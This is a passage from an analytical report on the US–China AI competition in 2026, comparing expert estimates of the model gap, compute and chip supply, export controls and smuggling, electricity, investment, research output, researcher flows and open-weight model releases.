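David Sacks, who had been the White House's "AI czar", gave an estimated range on 8 June. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that he thought too much regulation could cost the country its lead. His range fits CAISI's result for V4 Pro, the most recent official figure at the time, but its upper end exceeds every measurement from that summer. In July, the day after Kimi K3 came out, he said the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and he drew the same conclusion about regulation as he had when describing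 the US lead in June.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted to cut China off from American computing power. In the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he said that China was using every means available to stay only six to eight months behind the United States. He also said that the joint test had put Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in hacking, but the published assessment contains no such figure. The six-month figure is best treated as his own guess, though a reasonable one given the scores.

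Sullivan's figure of about six months is near the middle of the measurements. The Harvard Crimson reported that Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition and spoke beside Sullivan at Harvard, agreed that the United States was ahead on frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The Center for a New American Security's report *Red Lines* (2026) gave a more cautious estimate of three to 12 months, which covers nearly every result since 2024.

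The agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably relied on the same few measurements. McGuire cited the joint test directly. Their agreement does show that people who want very different policies accept an estimate of about six months. None of them sees the lag as a reason to relax, although it is still a fairly comfortable lead by the standard of 2026, when leading American companies released a new model every few months.

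The measurements in months stop in July, and there is less evidence from the autumn. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low gap of about 3%, measured in scores rather than time. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would match the one when Kimi K2.5 passed o3, near the top of the range since 2024.

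## Chips, data centres and electricity

The United States leads China by far more in compute than in models. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

### What the compute estimates count

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, and a chip that does twice as many calculations a second counts as two H100s.

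Estimates of each country's share vary because they count different things. The October figure comes from customs records and data on Chinese production, so it counts chips in the country where they end up. In May 2025 Epoch AI added up the performance of each country's large chip clusters. Epoch AI also tracks which companies own the chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses this ownership data to give China's share in gigawatts, a measure of the electricity the chips need.

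| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of large clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute that five large US companies own | End of 2025 | 71% | not applicable |
| Power needs of chips by owner | Latest ownership data | not stated | about 11% |

The cluster figure is probably the least reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds, because they covered only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. The fall from 15% to 10% in the table is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the two rows use different methods.

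Ownership records also don't show who uses the chips. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A Chinese company that rents computing from a data centre in Malaysia adds nothing to China's share, although its models benefit. All these estimates are based on the chips' theoretical performance, but poor software or a missing power connection can leave much of that capacity unused.

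Counting data centres is even less informative. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that the United States had 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small server hall counts the same as a giant one. Comparing the largest sites shows the difference in scale better. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

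### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI compared its newest, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's B300. Memory bandwidth in the table below is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. The memory figure for the Ascend 950 is for the faster of its two versions, and the chip's price is Epoch AI's assumption.

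| | Huawei Ascend 950 | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second (4-bit) | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 3.4 times |

The Huawei chip is more competitive on memory than on calculation, and the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. In 8-bit calculations, which are more precise, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100 from 2022. Epoch AI concluded that Huawei was about four years behind.

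Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI expected it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia produced 5.9 million. A company's total output is the number of chips multiplied by the compute in each:

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 H100-equivalents each ≈ 23 million

Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 H100-equivalents each ≈ 0.88 million

Nvidia made about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each had nearly seven times the compute, so Nvidia's total compute was about 26 times Huawei's. According to Chan, Huawei accounted for roughly half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sold in China in 2025, so doubling its output gives a crude total for China. That would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's total, and a US total would also include Google's and Amazon's own chips.

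Total output matters more than the speed of one chip because developers can link chips together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384, and the company planned to ship a system linking up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. Nvidia's standard system links 72, although its chips exchange data more freely. With enough slow chips, good networking and good software, a Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very strong model.

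A chip can do only one job at a time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can give a few important projects enough compute, but its low total limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve. A country can therefore have a seventh of its rival's compute while its best model is only six months behind. The shortage should hurt the second-best laboratory more than the best one, and a popular service more than a single training run.

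Huawei's software makes its shortage worse. Programmers have spent years adapting their work to Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### Advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory

Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips because they lack the best lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

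SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into a square millimetre. The process that TSMC of Taiwan uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expected TSMC to keep this two-to-one advantage until 2030. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but that commercial use was probably years away.

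In 2026, memory was holding Huawei back more than lithography. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to produce HBM.

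Because of this shortage, only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expected Huawei to build in 2026 would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower memory instead, which suits some stages of running a model better than others. The rest would depend on the stockpile and smuggled memory.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, but Nvidia is improving faster. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could buy at home, which Epoch AI considered implausible, its output would still be 11% of Nvidia's. In a separate forecast that made generous assumptions about Huawei's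 factories, the Council on Foreign Relations found that Huawei's total output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

These forecasts could be wrong about China's memory makers, whose output is growing quickly from almost nothing. Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which China devotes 18 times as much silicon to HBM by the end of 2030. In that case, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia made in 2026.

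America's lead in chips is vulnerable because it depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade could stop TSMC's deliveries. China would not necessarily gain from this, since Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as America's.

### Export controls from October 2022

The first Trump administration blocked TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept EUV lithography machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It expanded these controls a year later and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Just before leaving office, it issued the "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip sales to many other countries. The second Trump administration withdrew that rule in 2025, and Kratsios told Webster it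 had been "disastrous" because it left those markets open to Chinese exports.

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to the Hudson Institute. It later approved limited sales, but by the autumn Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the H20, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

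The administration published the H200's terms in the week that Kratsios testified. He described them to Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, according to Lima-Strong's transcript:

- Total exports of the H200 to China may not exceed 50% of the volume that American customers buy.
- Nvidia may export the chip only if American companies have a sufficient supply.
- Chinese companies may use it in China but may not buy it for data centres abroad, where they could compete with American cloud companies.
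- Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips and the Rubin chips due later in 2026 remain off limits.

Kratsios called the H200 "suboptimal" and said that the administration was "not opening the floodgates". The chip is suboptimal by American standards, but it has the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so it is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 8-bit calculations. He did not say how many chips the cap would allow.

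Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, objected that the H200 was "not trivial". He said it could help design nuclear weapons, bioweapons and nerve agents or plan military logistics, and asked how the administration would prevent such uses after the chips were delivered. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do all of these things. Foster said China had stolen them, and added, "More is better." Kratsios said officials could see from licence applications who the end users were. Foster doubted they could tell whether a customer who claimed to be developing drugs was really making nerve agents.

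Foster made the stronger argument. Kratsios was probably right that China could already do such work, but that suggests only that a few more chips would make little difference, and the rule could allow many. The 50% cap makes sense only if the number of chips matters, as Foster said. Neither man offered evidence of how much military work in China is limited by a lack of compute.

China's government did more to limit sales than the cap did. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to allow imports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said later that month that Chinese regulators had given approval and production would restart. But Brookings reported that by mid-May Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies because Beijing still objected, although Washington had approved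 sales to ten of them. Those 250,000 chips would have equalled more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output for the year.

### Rented and smuggled computing

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing from data centres in other countries. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that this was generally legal as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not put the chips to a forbidden use. The H200 rule bans Chinese data centres abroad, but it does not stop Chinese companies from renting when someone else owns the building and the chips. Renting is hard to measure, and some of it may be illegal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

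Smuggling is large enough to affect the national totals. Epoch AI estimated from court cases, journalism and other evidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate was 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million, which gives China a share of around 12%, close to the other estimates. At the top of the smuggling range, with everything else unchanged, the share would be about 16%.

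Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considered the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade records can have innocent causes. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the problem. It also reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, may have owners with ties to China.

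Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed were one subject of a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

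Huang's statement is more credible because it went against his company's interest. Smuggling is now hard to dismiss as a myth, but the statement doesn't help to choose between Epoch AI's low and high estimates. Senators of both parties wanted stricter enforcement. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that".

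### Whether the controls help or backfire

On the day Kratsios defended the H200 rule, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, attacked it before another House committee. Testifying for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, he called China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. He wanted Congress to reverse the rule and close the loopholes that let China buy, make and rent compute.

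The best evidence for this view comes from Chinese developers, who have no reason to praise American policy. At the Tsinghua meeting four days earlier, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said production capacity was the main bottleneck, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said the gap with the United States might be widening. DeepSeek's failure with R2 and Huawei's reliance on stockpiled memory also suggest that the controls are hurting Chinese companies.

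Opponents argue that the export controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cited. Chan thought the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term, partly because they had pushed AI laboratories to work with Huawei and other local suppliers. He wanted to keep the controls but use them selectively. Brookings called the broader policy a "misguided effort to keep China in a technological box".

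The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese chipmakers would have gained market share even without better chips once Washington barred their strongest competitor from selling its best products. Huawei's near doubling of output in 2026 is better evidence of real growth, although the company still fell further behind Nvidia.

The effect of the controls depends largely on what China would have done without them. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, its government set out to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Pottinger estimated that it had spent $145 billion on the industry since then and had just set aside nearly $70 billion more. He also quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that China's determination to innovate independently would remain "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia chips.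 If Wei is right, selling chips to China would not make it dependent on them. Beijing's refusal of the H20 and H200 fits that view.

Critics reasonably reply that Beijing may distrust American suppliers because Washington has cut off supplies before. Chan said that the controls kicked China's existing efforts "into high gear". Both explanations are probably partly true, and there is no way to test how much each contributed.

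The evidence that export controls help the US in the near term is stronger than the evidence that they will hurt it later. Chinese developers are short of compute now, while a strong Chinese rival emerging because of the controls is still a forecast, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. Strict controls therefore make sense if the race to AGI will be over by then. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, as Ding expects, there is more reason to worry about the chip industry China will have in 2040.

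### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity supply. When Begich asked what most limited the building of AI infrastructure, Kratsios said that in the United States "the growing bottleneck has been power". JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage and energy China's "expanding edge".

By official figures, China had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024, more than two and a half times the American total of about 1,300. It added around 430 gigawatts that year, and the United States added about 50. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time. Goldman Sachs forecast in late 2025 that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times what the bank expected the world's data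 centres to need.

American developers also wait a long time to connect to the grid. Power plants that began operating in 2023 had typically applied about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity at the data centre, which Kratsios said federal regulators had made easier.

Plentiful electricity helps China because less efficient chips need more power for the same work. RAND estimated that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If every chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the Huawei chips would need 450 megawatts and the Nvidia chips 150 megawatts. Assuming equal power use per chip probably overstates China's disadvantage, since the Nvidia chip uses more power than the Huawei one.

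| | 100,000 Nvidia B200s | 300,000 Huawei 910Cs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 150 megawatts | 450 megawatts | 300 megawatts |
| Electricity in a year | 1.3 billion kWh | 3.9 billion kWh | 2.6 billion kWh |
| Cost at 10 cents per kWh | $130 million | $390 million | $260 million |

The Chinese cluster uses an extra 300 megawatts, which costs $260 million a year. That is about 4% of the $6 billion that the Huawei chips would cost at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumed for the newer Ascend 950. A company that could not buy Nvidia's chips would probably accept the extra cost. The extra power is less than a thousandth of the generating capacity that China added in 2024.

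Electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. Matching Nvidia's whole output for 2026 would take about 46 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s, since each is equivalent to half an H100. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 69 gigawatts, a huge amount that China could plausibly supply within a few years. But Huawei was on course to make only 1.5 million chips of all kinds.

The United States has the reverse problem, in that a company may own chips it has no power to run. The compute estimates would still include those chips, so they may overstate the American lead. But with 72% of new compute in the United States and 10% in China, about six in seven of the new American chips would have to sit idle before the two countries were level. Power shortages could slow the growth of the American lead, especially if waits for grid connections get longer, but they are very unlikely to have erased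 it.

### Whether the compute gap narrowed

If Kratsios meant compute, the claim that the gap had begun to close by 2024 is probably wrong. In 2020 Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and nearly all of them used Nvidia. After October 2022 they could legally buy only weaker versions, while American companies moved on to better ones. China's stock of compute kept growing, but Stanford HAI found that world capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

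The best counter-evidence is in chip design, where Epoch AI once judged that China's hardware was closing the gap on paper, though it named manufacturing and software as major obstacles. Chinese companies were therefore getting better at designing AI chips during these years, even as it became harder for them to make or buy enough.

The gap has widened since 2024. The five largest American owners held 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of that year and 71% by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country has to more than double its supply every year to keep its share. Smuggling and renting have reduced the effect on Chinese laboratories, but both depend on American chips.

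Kratsios's claim of a "very obvious lead" is much stronger for chips than for models. In January 2026, American companies had the best chips and far more of them. By the end of the year, no forecast based on Huawei's own plans showed the company catching up before 2030.

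## Investment, research papers and researchers

American companies can buy more chips than Chinese ones partly because they have far more money. Their lead in private investment has grown greatly since 2020. In research, the balance has shifted in China's favor, and China already led on some measures before 2020.

### Private investment

Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) counts venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. American companies received $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion. Investment in American companies grew by 160% from 2024 and investment in Chinese companies by 32%, which implies 2024 totals of about $110 billion and $9.4 billion.

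| Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | $362 billion | $110 billion | 3.3 |
| 2024 | $110 billion | $9.4 billion | 11.7 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

The 2021 edition of the AI Index put AI investment in 2020 at $23.6 billion in the US and $9.9 billion in China, a ratio of 2.4. It used older data, so the comparison is rough, but the ratio is close to the two-to-one that Kratsios gave for venture funding in 2019. By 2024 the ratio was nearly five times as high as in 2020.

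A few very large deals explain much of the jump in 2025. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies received that year. The ratio of 23 therefore mostly reflects how much investors expect from a handful of American companies, and doesn't mean that American companies do 23 times as much research.

Chinese start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% from a year earlier, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That is more than Stanford HAI counted for all of 2025, though the two totals come from different methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the same quarter, which is consistent with the estimate by Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, that Chinese start-ups have access to a tenth of the money.

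### What the investment figures leave out

Private investment is a poor guide to total Chinese spending. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four main sources of money for AI and related technology: large companies, the government budget, state-owned banks, and stock markets together with state-backed venture funds. Counts of private deals leave out most of this money.

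BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March, up from 86 billion, and that the increase went largely to cloud computing and data centres. The investment totals exclude this spending because no outside investor bought a stake to pay for it. They also exclude Google's spending, but the omission distorts the Chinese total more, because OpenAI and Anthropic are start-ups that raise money from investors, while several of China's best laboratories belong to large companies.

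State investment is the other big omission. Government guidance funds, which Chinese authorities set up to earn a return and promote official priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages $7.7 billion a year, or $18.4 billion if all of it was invested in the last ten of those years. Adding the lower figure to China's private total for 2025 would cut the American advantage from 23 times to about 14 times, and adding the higher one would cut it to about 9 times. Some of this money may already be in the private total, because state funds can invest alongside private ones, so the reduction could be smaller.

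The US government also spends on AI, but much less. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. This spending differs somewhat from that of guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies rather than paying for work under contract.

State money may also achieve less per dollar. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes funding arriving faster than the industry can absorb it. But Beijing built its solar and electric-car industries the same way, so early waste does not mean the policy will fail.

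### Capital spending

Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lasting assets such as data centres, includes much of what the private-investment count misses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, or 84% of their 2024 total. That implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their planned spending for 2026 is nearly three times as much.

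In *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report, the American research firm Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies' AI capital spending to double to $139 billion in 2026. That is about 19% of the four American companies' total, and the firm put the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American level. The American advantage is therefore about five to one, much smaller than in private investment.

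The comparison is rough. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and the rest includes assets unrelated to AI. But the total leaves out Oracle and other American companies that build data centres.

BOFIT cited an earlier Rhodium Group estimate that American data-centre investment was ten times China's in 2025. That estimate probably covers different kinds of spending from the 2026 estimate, so the two don't show that China gained ground. Chinese AI spending in 2025 was about $68 billion if it doubled to $139 billion in 2026. Ten times that would be $680 billion, nearly as much as the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

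Forecasts for 2027 don't show China catching up either. Fitzgerald thought the four American companies would probably spend a combined $1 trillion, and Rhodium Group expected $193 billion in China, so the American companies would still spend about five times as much. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reported that Tencent, one of China's biggest spenders, expected its spending to stay close to the 2026 peak through 2027.

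The same money also buys less computing power in China, where companies depend partly on Huawei chips that do fewer calculations per dollar than Nvidia's. But Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, thought a lack of money would "be probably more decisive" than a lack of chips in the long run. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese AI laboratories' revenue covered less than 8% of the year's capital spending, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were spending more cash than they took in. DeepSeek's founder said his company couldn't afford to train the largest models.

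American companies are stretched as well. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and three of them had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. But for now they can raise money more easily than they can spend it. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

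### Counts of notable models

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models. Its staff add a model by hand if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations. A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so some models count for two countries.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) used Epoch AI's list to credit the United States with 50 notable models in 2025 and China with 30. Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, repeated these figures at a House roundtable in April 2026, according to his *Comments to the House Oversight Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence and American Power* (2026). Epoch AI had added more models to its list by late April, so Stanford HAI's revised *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 59 and 35 instead, which is nearly the same ratio.

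Earlier editions listed 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024, according to a summary from Fudan University. China's output almost certainly didn't double in 2025, even though its count rose from 15 to 30. Stanford HAI published the 2025 counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese models along with a finding that output had fallen in all major countries and regions since 2024. If so, the updated counts for 2024 must have been above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Most of the apparent growth came from Epoch AI adding older models to its list after the earlier edition appeared.

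China's share of notable models has probably risen since 2023, when the recorded ratio of US to Chinese models was four to one, but these figures don't show when it rose. They also don't measure quality, so each of Alibaba's 11 notable models in 2025 counted as much as the best model of the year.

### Papers, citations and patents

According to the 2021 AI Index, China overtook the United States in AI journal papers in 2017 and in citations of them in 2020, when it received 20.7% of the world total and the United States 19.8%. But American papers received about 40% of all citations to AI conference papers that year, and Chinese papers about 12%. Since AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, as Ding told the Senate, the United States still had a strong lead in influential research.

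In 2024 China produced 17.8% of AI papers of all kinds and the United States 7.3%. Chinese papers received 20.6% of citations and American papers 12.6%. The shares of papers are less precise than they look because the database listed no country for 39% of that year's papers, a sudden increase. The missing country data may explain some of the three-percentage-point fall in the American share of papers that year.

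The most-cited papers give a better idea of influence. Stanford HAI lists each year's 100 most-cited AI papers and credits each paper to every country where one of its authors works.

| Year of publication | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

This is strong support for the claim that the gap was closing. But until 2023 it closed almost entirely because the American count fell, while the Chinese count rose by only one. Some of China's rise in 2024 may not have been a gain on other countries. The ten places that Stanford HAI lists had 155 credits in total that year, up from 119 in 2023, so more of the papers had authors in several countries. The 2024 list could also change as its papers collect more citations.

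Some of the American decline comes from companies publishing less. Papers written only by company researchers made up 17 of the top 100 in 2021 and six in 2024, although companies now develop more than 90% of notable models. If all 11 lost papers had been American, they would explain more than half of the 18-paper fall in the American count. Companies still have the discoveries they don't publish, so the table overstates how much of its research lead the United States lost, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

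The shift towards China was even faster in patents. The American share of AI patents granted worldwide fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, while China's rose from under 20% to 74.2%. If both shares had changed at a steady rate, China would have passed the United States around 2018.

Most Chinese patents have less influence than American ones, at least judging by citations in later patents. American patents received 52% of those citations between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 30%. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, which favours the United States. But after ten years, 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, so citations are an imperfect measure of an invention's value.

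China already led the United States in journal papers and patents in 2020, so an account that starts that year leaves out much of its rise. Between 2020 and 2024, China gained ground in the most influential research, where the United States had held a comfortable lead.

### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) treats them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

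| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China already educated more of these researchers than the United States did in 2019, but most of them left. By 2022 China was keeping many more of them, and the American lead in the share of researchers working in each country had fallen from 48 percentage points to 14. The United States kept a much bigger lead among the top 2%, with 57% working there and 12% in China. NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample because companies that publish less are underrepresented.

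The change came mainly from new graduates staying in China rather than established researchers returning. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

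Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI. Policy has also made it harder to move to the United States. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, when hiring from abroad. The following month China introduced a visa that young science and technology graduates could get without a job offer. China's 2026 travel curbs have also made it harder for its own AI experts to leave.

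Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States dropped by 89% between 2017 and 2025, including an 80% drop in the last year. The underlying measure is arrivals minus departures, so part of the fall may be people leaving. Net arrivals peaked in 2022 and had fallen by 92% by 2025. If the 80% drop also refers to net arrivals, they had already fallen by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. The H-1B fee came too late in 2025 to explain most of that year's drop.

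These figures leave out researchers in China, so they can't show whether China gained the people that the United States lost. For the same reason, they don't support Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. They include 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, over four times as many as in India, which ranks second among the countries covered.

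### Which gaps narrowed between 2020 and 2024

The gap in private investment widened a great deal. Chinese state funds make the American lead smaller than the headline figures suggest, but the total gap would have narrowed only if there had been a huge, unexplained rise in Chinese state spending. The capital-spending figures cover too few years to test Kratsios's claim, although American companies were still far ahead in 2026.

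The gap narrowed in the most-cited papers and in where leading researchers work. It probably narrowed in notable models too, though the changing lists make that less certain. China already led in journal papers, in educating future researchers and probably in patents.

Kratsios was right that a comfortable lead had shrunk if he meant influential research and the people who do it. But in private investment, the measure he had used in 2019, the American lead was several times larger by 2024.

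## Who uses American and Chinese models

At the January hearing, Sheri Biggs suggested to Kratsios that China could win customers without having the best models. She said its open-weight models appealed to companies and governments that wanted to run AI on their own machines and adapt it with their own data. She asked how this threatened the American AI stack and what could be done about it.

According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios first said that America's competitors release models openly "because they are behind". He then agreed that many companies and governments would want open models for the reasons Biggs had given, and said that the United States needed "a viable American option". Being behind is a motive for giving a model away, but Biggs was right to worry if that strategy works.

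### Why companies release open models

A company with a weaker model can't charge much for it, so it may gain more by giving it away and attracting users. A shortage of chips could have the same effect, because customers who download a model have to find their own chips to run it. DW (2026) linked American chip controls to Chinese companies' preference for open models built on "good enough" technology. According to Basira (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, attributed China's open releases partly to a lack of computing power for serving customers.

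If Chinese companies release their models openly because the models are weak, they should stop as they catch up, but if the reason is a shortage of chips, they should continue. Moonshot posted the parameters of Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model, 11 days after launching it in July 2026, which fits the chip explanation better. But Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models, and as of October Moonshot had not released the parameters of its successor, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

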